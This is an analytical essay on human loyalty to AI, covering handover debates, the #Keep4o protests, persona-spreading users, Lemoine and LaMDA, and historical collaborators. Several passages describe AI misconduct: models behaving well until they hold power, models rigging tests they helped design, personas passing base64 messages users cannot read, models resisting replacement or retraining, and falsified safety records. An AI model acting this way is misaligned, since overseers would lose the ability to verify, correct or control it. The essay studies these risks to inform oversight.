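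The distinction is sound, and it fits most of the remarks in the table. Driving an ambulance is a task, and so is running a laboratory that a university can close. Distributing a society's resources is much closer to governing, but Amodei offered that as one possibility rather than a recommendation. A practical test is who can take the decision back. A health minister who lets an AI schedule operations still governs if the minister can switch it off the following week.

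The line can move without anyone deciding to move it. After ten years, the hospital may have no staff who know how to schedule operations, and the minister would then have only formal power to switch the system off. People can't sensibly overrule decisions they don't understand, and Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will soon have no understanding of finance, politics or science.

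AI companies may be the first place where this happens. Apollo Research warns about the risks of "handoff", in which AI systems take over the work of building AI. According to Mowshowitz, it wants the government to use reports to find out quickly how much of that work companies have automated. Each experiment that a company delegates to AI is a task in Amodei's sense, but together these experiments could give AI systems a lot of influence over what their successors are like, even if all of the company's leaders oppose handover.

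Other people at Anthropic have also rejected handover. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined the company in 2024, denied and disavowed what Ball calls the silent consensus. Mowshowitz also found that Amodei's reply matched his other public statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and cites much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Those statements are better evidence about the company than about Amodei, who can disagree with his colleagues.

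Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build a general substitute for human labour at all, and that nobody has voted on that. This criticism doesn't depend on guessing Amodei's motives. When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to governments, he favoured some kind of joint oversight by elected governments but said he didn't know about handing it over. Lovely has found a real gap between Amodei's principles and his company's conduct, but it concerns a company's power over the public, and an executive could keep that power without wanting an AI to rule.

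There is moderate evidence that some people at Anthropic favour some form of handover, from Axios's anonymous sources and from the statements by other Anthropic leaders that Williams points to. There is little evidence that Amodei favours one.

It is unclear how many people share this view. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. The estimate is Teslo's personal impression, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing about it. Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI company staff on the question.

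The information about the public is better. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about possible futures with AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the respondents didn't find Silicon Valley's visions of utopia desirable.

### Whether supporting handover is loyalty to an AI

Someone who supports handover because AI would govern better needn't have any allegiance to an AI, since they would stop supporting one that governed badly. Alexander's condition makes this explicit. Anyone who supports handover only if alignment is proven has already said that a misaligned system shouldn't get authority, so their support isn't allegiance to such a system.

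Believing that AI rule is inevitable doesn't imply loyalty either. Teslo's acquaintance sounded resigned, and a resigned person may do nothing for an AI beyond their job. But the belief gives an ambitious person a reason to side with an AI for reward, because it makes sense to befriend a future ruler early. The OpenAI employee roon's remark about trading with a future world of machines can be read that way.

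Successionists come closest to allegiance, since some would accept enormous harm to humanity for the sake of what AI might become. But those who say "provided something better took our place" have set their own condition, so they could reject Claude and wait for a better successor. Someone would be loyal in the sense meant here only if they would welcome an AI's rule whatever its goals were, and give up something to bring it about.

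Asking supporters what would change their minds would therefore reveal more than asking whether they support handover. Someone who supports it on principle should be able to name evidence that would count against a particular system, such as a finding that it had deceived its testers. Someone loyal to the system would be more likely to excuse the deception.

### When nobody can check the condition

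A condition protects people only if someone can tell whether the AI has met it. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish an AI's benevolence. Current methods of checking are imperfect, and a capable misaligned system would have a reason to behave well until it held power. After a full handover, supporters who discovered their mistake might be unable to withdraw their support, and they would have helped a misaligned AI as effectively as its devoted followers.

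Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's most advanced model has a 70% chance of being aligned. An independent test is passed by 95% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones. The company then runs a second test that the model helped design. A misaligned model can use that role to hide its faults, so 90% of misaligned models pass. Continued human rule is worth 0, rule by an aligned AI is worth 10, and rule by a misaligned AI is worth −100.

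| | Independent test | Test the model helped to design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model which passes is aligned | about 92% | about 71% |
| Expected value of handing over | about +1 | about −22 |

With these values, handover is worthwhile only if the chance of alignment is above about 91%. Passing the independent test raises the chance just above that threshold, but passing the other test barely raises it from the original 70%. A supporter who relied on the second test would be taking a terrible gamble while believing the condition had been met.

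To add Davidson's comparison to the same calculation, suppose that keeping humans in charge carries some risk of a human takeover, and that such a takeover is also worth −100. Handing over authority after the model's own test would then be better only if that risk were above about 22%. Much of the disagreement between careful supporters and critics may be about how likely a human takeover is and how often a misaligned model would pass the test, neither of which anyone knows.

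AI may well supply part of the proof, because companies already use it in safety research. In a discussion on *rohinmshah's Shortform*, commenters disagreed over whether Google DeepMind's plan amounts to having AIs do "our alignment homework". One objected that the company believes several of its other methods could work on much more powerful systems. The same discussion compares training an AI to hiring a worker who comes in ten thousand copies and thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. If those copies wrote the safety report on themselves, human reviewers could read only a tiny part of the work behind it.

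The people checking the AI might also have little time. Under Plan C, as Buterin describes it, the careful companies would release their AI just before the others caught up, so the final checks would have a deadline. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is following a similar strategy and expects it to have less than a month's lead to use for alignment research. If this critic's estimate is about right, the people checking would have to decide within weeks whether to trust a system more capable than they are, knowing that a refusal might let a less careful rival win.

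People in that position might lower their standard without noticing, even if they felt no attachment to the model. In the experiments on deference, people with no loyalty to the AI often accepted its wrong advice. Those who had grown attached to the model would accept weak proof more readily, and neither they nor their colleagues could easily tell attachment from good judgment.

### Whether supporters stand to gain

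Staff who hold shares in an AI company gain if customers and governments rely more on its models, so wider use of AI for tasks would make many supporters of a handover richer. Giving AI full authority could make them poorer. Their shares are valuable because courts enforce ownership, and an AI with authority to rearrange the world could decide that a few thousand engineers shouldn't own so much of it. An employee who wanted only money would therefore prefer an AI that does all the work without changing property law.

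Publicly supporting handover was also bad for business in 2026. Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it would feed a public backlash. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than a week when the dispute began, and its shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday. Amodei had a commercial reason to deny supporting handover, so his denial deserves a little less weight, though this is no evidence that it was false. By the same reasoning, an Anthropic employee who defended handover in public would probably be sincere.

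The critics have interests too. Altman and Ball work for OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, and Alexandr Wang, who wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, leads AI at Meta. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Mowshowitz also thought that what the Axios report attributed to "top AI executives" was largely a line often heard from OpenAI.

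None of these interests makes an argument wrong. Anyone can judge Alexander's case for an aligned ruler, or Ball's about the balance of power, by its reasoning. Interests matter more when the public has to take someone's word. If a company announced that its model had passed every test and was fit to govern, outsiders would be relying on people with fortunes at stake, some of whom might also be fond of the model. Independent evaluators with no shares in the company and full access to the model would be a much better source.

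Asking about a competitor's model can reveal attachment to a particular AI, and it could also help separate financial motives from principle. Suppose Google's Gemini did better than Claude on the same tests, and its victory would make an Anthropic employee's shares worthless. If she would still accept Gemini as ruler, neither her wealth nor attachment to Claude explains her view. If she would accept only Claude, her argument about good government is missing a step, and a colleague could reasonably ask her for it.

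## Defending a model's continued existence and autonomy

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from most users of ChatGPT. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The protest is the clearest case so far of people defending a model against the company that made it. The protesters' demands are mixed evidence of loyalty to an AI, although from the outside the protest looked a lot like it.

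GPT-4o's reprieve was temporary, as Wu (2026) describes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

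The #keep4o movement replied with its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). It demanded continued access to the model, a public apology and the release of the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run it. Campaigners said they would cancel their subscriptions together if OpenAI refused, and they urged regulators to investigate the company.

Customers fighting to save GPT-4o complained that OpenAI staff had mocked them. They quoted roon, the employee who had spoken of trading with a future world of machines, as calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon. Roon wanted this model gone despite his strong belief in machine progress. Few of the customers could have owned shares in OpenAI, which wasn't publicly traded at the time, so people can evidently grow attached to a model without firm-positioning.

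### How losing a choice became a matter of rights

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 13% showed dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% showed emotional attachment and 6.3% showed both, so roughly a third showed at least one. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public.

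Some users cared about 4o in particular, not ChatGPT in general. One had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Few of the posts described moving a companion to another company's model. An engineer who feels she has worked with one colleague through several versions of Claude has a different kind of attachment, which would survive an upgrade.

Lai also wanted to know why grief and inconvenience turned into a protest about rights. Lai used lists of phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 on how strongly it complained about losing a choice, and to check whether it used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say.

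| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Used the language of rights | Used the language of grief or friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words like "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

People who felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them were much more likely to talk about rights, but no more likely to mention friendship or loss. Lai compares this to reactance, the tendency to resist more strongly when someone openly takes away a freedom. On this account, users already had complaints about their work or their companions, and losing the choice gave them a principle to appeal to.

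The evidence for that is thin. The increase depends on about 16 of the 31 posts in the bottom row, and someone who writes "forced" is already close to making an argument about rights. Lai treats the result as an association and calls the jump suggestive. The campaign's press release went much further, saying the study "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable.

The rights in question mostly belonged to the users. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." That is a customer's demand, and it would be just as reasonable if GPT-4o had no aims.

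### What the campaigners asked for

Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Some kind of demand appeared in 27,560 posts, nearly half of the readable ones.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself or take responsibility | 46% |
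| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop switching models or restricting their behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising people who are close to an AI | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people, users or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model long-term or let people run it themselves | 4% |

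A post could make several demands. Only the row on rights and welfare clearly covers appeals on the AI's behalf, and it also includes appeals on behalf of humans. That row makes up about 6% of all readable posts, so the share that explicitly argued for the AI's interests was probably smaller. Wu hasn't yet checked how reliably the model sorted the demands, and has done only preliminary checks on how it sorted people's reasons. Still, the gap between 6% and a majority is too large for ordinary sorting errors to explain.

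Public demands can hide private feelings, though. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "My AI lover disappeared this summer", reports that at least two platforms removed user-created companions on July 15, 2026, the day new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. Some users complained or sued, saying they weren't emotionally dependent and were defending their "digital intellectual property". The reporters, who spoke to more than ten people, thought these users were avoiding the word love. Similar feelings may have motivated some #Keep4o posts about subscriptions and notice periods.

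### A service, a relationship or the model's interests

One way to tell what someone is defending is to ask what would satisfy them. Someone who wants a service back should accept a replacement that works equally well. Someone who wants a relationship back needs the same model, or at least the same character. Someone defending the model's own interests would want things to go well for it even if they could never speak to it again.

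Some campaigns are plainly about a service. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked the company to keep one of them as "an established interface" that people rely on for work, education and accessibility.

GPT-4o is harder to classify because many users said that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim using 14 emotionally difficult conversations written by a clinical psychologist. The researchers ran each conversation five times with three OpenAI models, and an automated system scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

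| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice. In one conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

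If the scores are right, many users had access to an equally empathetic model and still wanted GPT-4o, which suggests they saw it more as a relationship than a service. But the first author's company sells the scoring system, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. The test also used GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, without the memories and shared jokes that users had built up. Someone who missed GPT-4o's humour could be right that the new model was worse company, even if it was equally empathetic.

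OpenAI could have offered to keep GPT-4o running for a closed group of researchers, but nobody seems to have asked the campaigners about this third possibility. It would not have helped a user who missed Rui, but it should have relieved one who was worried about GPT-4o itself. The users who spoke of killing the model might have been in either group, since people use the same words whether they have lost a friend or fear for one.

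Even people who only wanted their companion back helped keep a model with known faults in use. OpenAI had rolled back one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that once many users are attached to a model, changing it for safety reasons becomes politically and commercially difficult. Naito collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the switch to GPT-5 and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment.

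Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. The posts can't confirm that, because they are a small sample found by keyword, and English speakers may joke more on X. The safety argument doesn't depend on the explanation. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, and it might have done so even if the old model's faults had been worse.

### Users who spread a chatbot's messages

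Some users did more than ask for a model back. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes users who began to work on behalf of chatbot personas. Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and repeatedly found this pattern from April 2025 onward, usually starting with GPT-4o.

A user would announce that an AI had "awakened" and post its manifesto, often about spirals and consciousness. The user's earlier interests disappeared from the account, and soon the AI was writing most of the posts. In about 30% of cases, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the user then took on a project. Some spread "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files detailed enough to recreate a persona on another model, and some campaigned for AI rights.

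In one example, two personas exchanged messages in base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance, so the users who passed the messages along presumably didn't know what they contained. Lopez decoded them and found commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life, but the users would have passed along a worse message just as readily.

The users spent months promoting what an AI appeared to want, which is closer to allegiance than signing a petition is. Lopez considers three ways to understand the personas: as friends with human-like wishes, as parasites that spread at their users' expense, or as early attempts at a takeover. Lopez thinks the harmful pattern most likely emerged without malicious intent.

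A commenter objected that the users may simply have been altruists. If they believed that a conscious being was in trouble and needed them to post odd texts on Reddit, posting them was natural, and their mistake was the belief itself. Lopez accepted that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought that many users also enjoyed how important the AI made them feel. If so, they were getting a kind of reward, and any who would lose interest as soon as the persona stopped calling them special weren't loyal to it.

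It is also unclear whether the users were serving the personas' aims or their own. Lopez mentions personas that opposed the talk of spirals and appeared to be mirroring their users. A persona that argues for AI rights may likewise be mirroring a user who already believed in them, although Lopez was struck by how often the same themes came up for people with very different interests.

Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. The cases came from people who chose to post, one person collected them, and there was no comparison group. The behaviour may not have lasted. In the discussion of *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same subject, someone who had tracked the original cases reported that only about half were still active in December. Several participants suspected this was because of the loss of GPT-4o. Users whose devotion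 faded when the company changed the model were probably responding to that model's habits rather than making a lasting commitment to AI.

### The engineer who took LaMDA's side

The best-known employee to take a model's side is Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. In late 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's unreleased chatbot system, for discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe it was a person. LaMDA told him it feared being turned off, and he said it wanted researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it.

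Lemoine took his case to Google executives, who rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of a congressional committee and, in June 2022, published some of his conversations with LaMDA. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. The company said its reviewers had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it.

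This was a divergence case, because Google wanted silence and LaMDA had apparently asked for recognition. Lemoine gave up a well-paid job to pursue what he thought LaMDA wanted, so his weight on the AI's aims in the motive formula was almost certainly above zero. He also acted openly, which let his employer and the public judge his claims.

It is much less certain that LaMDA had the aims Lemoine was defending. Early in the published conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and it agreed. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear, but that would explain its answers to him just as well.

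One engineer's case doesn't show how common this is. But LaMDA was persuasive enough that a technically trained employee risked his career, and it was far less capable than the models AI staff now work with all day.

### Caring about a model's welfare and still correcting it

Lemoine's central question was whether an AI can have interests that people ought to respect. Someone can take that question seriously without being loyal to any AI, just as someone can campaign for decent food and an end to solitary confinement in prisons without wanting the prisoners released.

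A person could think that a model might suffer and still want the company to retrain it. If a model had been cheating on its tests, an advocate for its welfare might ask the company to keep a copy of the old weights and avoid any training method that seemed to distress it, but still want the cheating to stop. Someone with allegiance to the model would want it to keep pursuing whatever goal the cheating served.

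Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but not to act on those preferences. The first interview, with Claude Sonnet 3.6, produced requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss the model, and Anthropic provided both.

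Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said it was at peace with its retirement but wanted somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic gave it a newsletter and kept it available to paying users. Staff review each essay before posting it and can veto it, though they expect to do so rarely.

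Anthropic gives several reasons for its policies on old models, and it calls concern for the models themselves the most speculative. Another reason is that users and researchers value old models. A third is safety, since some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and a model that expects decent treatment may have less reason to resist. A company that didn't care about Claude at all could adopt the same policies to lower that risk and please its customers.

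A model's welfare is hard to separate from its aims, because some philosophical theories hold that a being does well to the extent that it gets what it wants. On those theories, anyone who cares about a model's welfare has to give its wishes some weight. Anthropic did this when it granted Opus 3 a newsletter, but it still decided when to retire the model and kept control of what the model published. This kind of advocate treats a model's wishes as one consideration among many and can refuse those that would weaken human oversight, which a loyal follower would have trouble doing.

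Advocates also need evidence beyond what a model says about itself. *Persona Parasitology* points out that personas that appear to suffer, or really do, may spread more because people respond to them. Lopez observed that future models will be able to learn that the #Keep4o campaign worked. A misaligned model that wanted to avoid retraining could therefore plead for its life whether or not it really had one. An advocate who supported better research into AI welfare, and accepted that models could be corrected in the meantime, would be hard to exploit in this way.

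### Which protective acts show allegiance

Some ways of protecting a model are much better evidence of allegiance than others. The table lists them from weakest evidence to strongest. The order is a judgment based on how many other motives could explain each act, since nobody has measured how often loyal and disloyal people do each one.

| Act | Other likely motives | Evidence of allegiance |
|---|---|---|
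| Signing a petition to keep a model, or cancelling a subscription | Wanting a service or a companion back | Very weak |
| Arguing in public that AI systems may have interests | Concern for anything that might suffer | Very weak |
| Spreading a persona's messages or moving it to another model | Curiosity, or enjoying its praise | Weak |
| Giving up a job to plead for a model openly | Conscience, or a wish for attention | Moderate |
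| Secretly copying a model or sabotaging its retraining | Fondness, theft, or fear that retraining would hide a fault | Fairly strong |
| Hiding a model's misconduct from its overseers, at one's own expense | Fear of blame | Strong |

Lemoine lost his job for what he did, which is good evidence that he cared about LaMDA. Secrecy can help show what someone wants for a model, because a person who thinks it deserves better treatment usually has something to gain from arguing for that publicly, while a person who wants it to escape correction may have to work in secret.

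Hiding misconduct comes last only because of the condition that the person loses something by it. If an engineer discovers, a week before a launch, that a model has been falsifying its safety records, reporting it could delay the launch and lower the value of her shares, so she might keep quiet even if she had only bet on the company. If she instead discovers that an old model has been sabotaging work on its replacement, which the company needs for next year's revenue, her silence would hurt the company and her own shares, and mainly benefit the old model.

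The acts that most clearly reveal loyalty to an AI aren't always the most harmful. Thousands of petitioners with no allegiance to GPT-4o got OpenAI to restore it, while Lemoine gave up far more and didn't change how Google treated LaMDA. A company worried about its models should therefore watch for public pressure to keep a faulty one as well as for disloyal staff.

There appears to be no public case of an AI company employee committing either of the last two acts for a model's sake. This is weak reassurance, because both acts are secret and companies might not publicise any they found. A company could learn more from its staff's silence if it paid them to report a model's misconduct, and paid the most for reports that delay a launch. This would remove most of the financial reason to keep quiet. If an engineer knew about the misconduct, had no blame to fear and still gave up the money, concern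 for the model would be one of the few motives left.

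## What opportunists did when power changed hands

There is no publicly known case of an AI company employee secretly serving a model, but many people have helped a foreign army, a new dictatorship or another country's intelligence service. Historians and security researchers have studied why they did it, what they gained and how long they continued. Their work gives some evidence on whether people who join a side for gain come to believe in it, and how readily they switch to the next winner.

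### Advantage and conviction in occupied France

After Germany defeated France in June 1940, Marshal Philippe Pétain set up an authoritarian government in Vichy and chose to work with the occupiers. In 1968 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished two kinds of collaboration. "State collaboration" was a calculation by people who expected Germany to win and wanted the best terms for France. "Collaborationism" came from conviction, and its followers identified with Germany's cause.

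In practice the two overlapped. Many who claimed to serve the national interest also had careers or profits to protect, according to History News Network's *How History Will Judge the Complicit*. The convinced collaborators had personal reasons too. Some belonged to an old elite that felt left-wing governments had robbed it of power, while others would never have had successful careers in normal times. Both groups had concluded that siding with Germany would improve their prospects. *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* (Lemmes, 2008) treats Hoffmann's distinction as one of degree.

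Few of the French firms that worked for Germany during the occupation did so out of conviction. Most wanted to survive, to profit or both. German projects made up about half of the French construction industry's turnover in 1942 and 80% in the first half of 1944. Some new firms owned no machines and hired out workers to the Organisation Todt, which built Germany's coastal defences.

These firms kept working for Germany well after its defeat had become likely. Germany paid well and could confiscate the equipment of a firm that refused. An opportunist paid for each job has little reason to leave until the payments stop, whereas someone hoping for a share of the victory has to keep judging which side will win.

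Politicians and party members had made the second kind of bet. The collaborationist parties had perhaps 150,000 members at their peak in 1942, but the upper and middle classes largely withdrew in 1943 and 1944. Those who stayed were more radical, probably in part because the half-hearted had left. Lemmes also describes the remaining members' goals as hardening, so some of them may have become more radical themselves.

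Even people who risked their lives for a cause didn't always believe in it. A French legion recruited volunteers to fight the Soviet Union alongside Germany, and in autumn 1941 the German military administration judged only 30–40% of them to be idealists. The rest were unemployed men and adventurers, most with broken careers. A sacrifice is weaker evidence of loyalty when the person has few good alternatives, so it would be stronger evidence from a wealthy AI engineer, who would have more of them.

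The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas also found that people in civil wars may help a side without sympathizing with it. His book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) compares many conflicts and examines villages in the Argolid, a region of Greece, during the 1940s. Kalyvas argued that collaboration depends more on which side controls a village than on which side the villagers prefer. Once an armed group is strong enough there to protect its friends and punish its enemies, most people cooperate with it. If the other side takes the village, they tend to cooperate with that side instead. Some informers cared about neither side and used the fighters to settle private quarrels.

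### Why allies who join for gain desert

Governments also side with the stronger power, which scholars of international relations call "bandwagoning". In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) argued that states often do this for reward, whereas Stephen Walt, an influential writer on alliances, had treated it mainly as giving in to a threat. Some states, which Schweller calls "jackals", follow a rising power in the hope of sharing its gains. Others join the winning side once the outcome of a war is clear, or join a cause because it looks like the wave of the future.

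Fascist Italy behaved much like a jackal, staying out of the war in 1939 and then attacking France in June 1940, when France was already collapsing. Italy signed an armistice with the Allies in September 1943 and declared war on Germany a month later. Romania and Bulgaria changed sides in 1944. Hungary's ruler also tried to leave the war, but German troops already occupied the country, and Germany replaced him with a local fascist.

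An ally that joined for gain can sensibly desert long before defeat is certain. Suppose it gains 10 if its side wins, loses 20 if its side loses, and gets 0 by leaving. When the chance of victory is 80%, staying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. When the chance falls to 60%, staying is worth −2, so the ally does better to leave even though its side will probably win.

Now suppose the ally has committed crimes for its side and would lose 15 by leaving, because the enemy would punish it. It will stay until the chance of victory falls below about 17%. It looks far more loyal, even though it wants the same things as before.

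Vichy's leaders were in roughly this position. They began collaborating because they expected Germany to win, but they continued even after they stopped expecting it. By then their regime could survive only if Germany won or negotiated a peace. Talleyrand, a French diplomat who served one regime after another, said that treason is a matter of dates, a remark that Ignatieff (2023) applies to Vichy. Dates also affect how risky it is to leave, since someone who deserts early has less to answer for. An amnesty would help distinguish trapped followers from convinced ones, because only the trapped have a reason to accept it.

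### Germans who joined the Nazi party after it took power

The largest body of evidence on late joiners comes from the Nazi party's membership cards. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, used an AI model to read 16.3 million card images covering about 11 million members. In a sample of 1,000 cards, the model's transcriptions matched those made by hand on 92.1% of the entries.

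Joining the Nazi Party was risky until early 1933. The party had about 850,000 members in late 1932, but it had just lost roughly two million votes between two elections. Most people waited even after Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933. Membership surged only after the election of March 5, when the party won 44% of the vote and no doubt remained about who would rule. Propaganda chief Joseph Goebbels had already noted in February that formerly hostile police officers were "now all Nazis".

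On May 1 the party froze admissions, ostensibly to keep out pure opportunists. When it partly lifted the freeze in 1937, a second wave of members joined. More than nine-tenths of all members joined after the takeover, according to Falter (2013).

Civil servants and teachers were prominent among those who rushed to join the Nazi Party in 1933. The earliest members were overwhelmingly male and disproportionately middle class, while later ones increasingly resembled the general population. The SS, the party's elite paramilitary force, remained younger and better educated. Among members with a portrait on file, about 39% of those in the SS wore Nazi symbols in it, compared with 30% of the others. Bosshart and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stronger commitment, though some men might have worn the symbols out of ambition.

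Companies that had backed the Nazi party early did well. The economists Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth found that shares of firms connected to the party outperformed others by 5% to 8% as it took power. The benefit to ordinary members is less clear. *Rise and fall in the Third Reich*, published in The Conversation, reports that members rose further socially than non-members, but apparently not because they belonged to the party. It had attracted educated, ambitious people who were already on their way up.

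After the first person in a town, workplace or family joined the Nazi Party, others from the same group tended to follow, and the rate of joining peaked within five years. Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party* (2026) describes the later members as largely "ordinary men" drawn in by propaganda and social pressure. That is plausible, but the membership cards don't show whether people joined because of pressure or other local causes, such as a factory closing. Many late joiners may have been neither opportunists nor believers, and may have joined because their colleagues did.

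It is much harder to find out whether these people came to believe. The cards don't record belief, and members' statements after 1945 are suspect because many were defending themselves in denazification proceedings, as The National Interest's *New Sources Reveal Why Germans Joined Hitler’s Nazi Party* points out. In 580 earlier essays, from 1934, members explained why they had joined. National renewal appeared as a reason in 63% of the essays, social belonging in 53% and antisemitism in only 26%. The writers were mostly early, committed members competing for a prize, so even enthusiasts often joined for one part of the programme and ended up supporting all of it.

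Resignation rates are a poor guide to belief. TheArticle's *Who were the Nazis?* reports that 250,000 members resigned from the Nazi party before January 1933 and almost half a million during the dictatorship. Given the party's size, that is around a fifth of those who joined before the takeover, compared with roughly one in twenty members in the 12 years afterwards. The early joiners left at a higher rate even though they were presumably more committed. They could leave a struggling party with little risk, whereas resigning from a ruling party could look like opposition. Most late joiners never had to choose between the party and a rival that was clearly winning, and when Germany lost, the Allies abolished the party.

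The best-known evidence that people's actions change them comes from men who hadn't sought power. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. Before its first massacre, in Poland in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once. Killing became routine over the following months, and some men grew eager, most complied and a minority kept avoiding it.

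Browning stressed conformity and pressure from comrades. Daniel Goldhagen replied in 1996 that the men killed willingly because they already held murderous antisemitic beliefs. If Browning is closer to the truth, taking part changed how the men felt about killing, much as preparing to argue one side of a debate changes people's opinion of that side. But a man can get used to killing without adopting the cause it serves, so even this case is only partial evidence of conversion.

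### Why public loyalty can collapse quickly

A ruler who wants to know how many followers are sincere can't find out by asking them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for what people do when, under social pressure, they express views they don't hold. These people watch each other, and each will speak out only when enough others have.

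An example adapted from Kuran's work shows how fragile the result can be. Ten officials privately dislike their ruler. One will protest whatever the others do, and two will join once two others have protested. The next six will join after 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 others have, and the last will never protest. At first one official protests and nobody follows, so the ruler seems secure. Then one of the two becomes slightly bolder and will join after only one other. He joins the first, which is enough for the next official, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting, though nobody else's attitude has changed.

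Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of Communist governments in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. The same reasoning could also explain a rush to join, as perhaps happened in Germany in March 1933. Like the ruler, an AI company where everybody professes faith in the model can't tell from what people say in public whether one bad week would turn most of them into critics.

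False loyalty may also become real. Kuran argued that when nobody voices doubts in public, people hear fewer reasons to doubt, and those who grow up in such a society may never think of any. The Polish poet Czesław Miłosz, who was a diplomat for Poland's Communist government before defecting in 1951, described a faster change among writers he knew. He thought that careerism couldn't fully explain why they had come to support the party, and that many found it a relief to stop resisting. Once such a writer accepts that there is no other way, "he eats with relish, his movements take on vigor, his color returns" (quoted by History News Network). Miłosz was describing lightly disguised acquaintances, so his account doesn't show how often this happened. Collaboration didn't always lead to lasting loyalty, since Miłosz had collaborated himself and still left.

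### Americans who spied for money or out of loyalty

Spies are a useful comparison because they secretly serve one principal while working for another. The US defence department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or related offences. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) compared 209 of them by when their offences began. "Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause that the person put before the United States.

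| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
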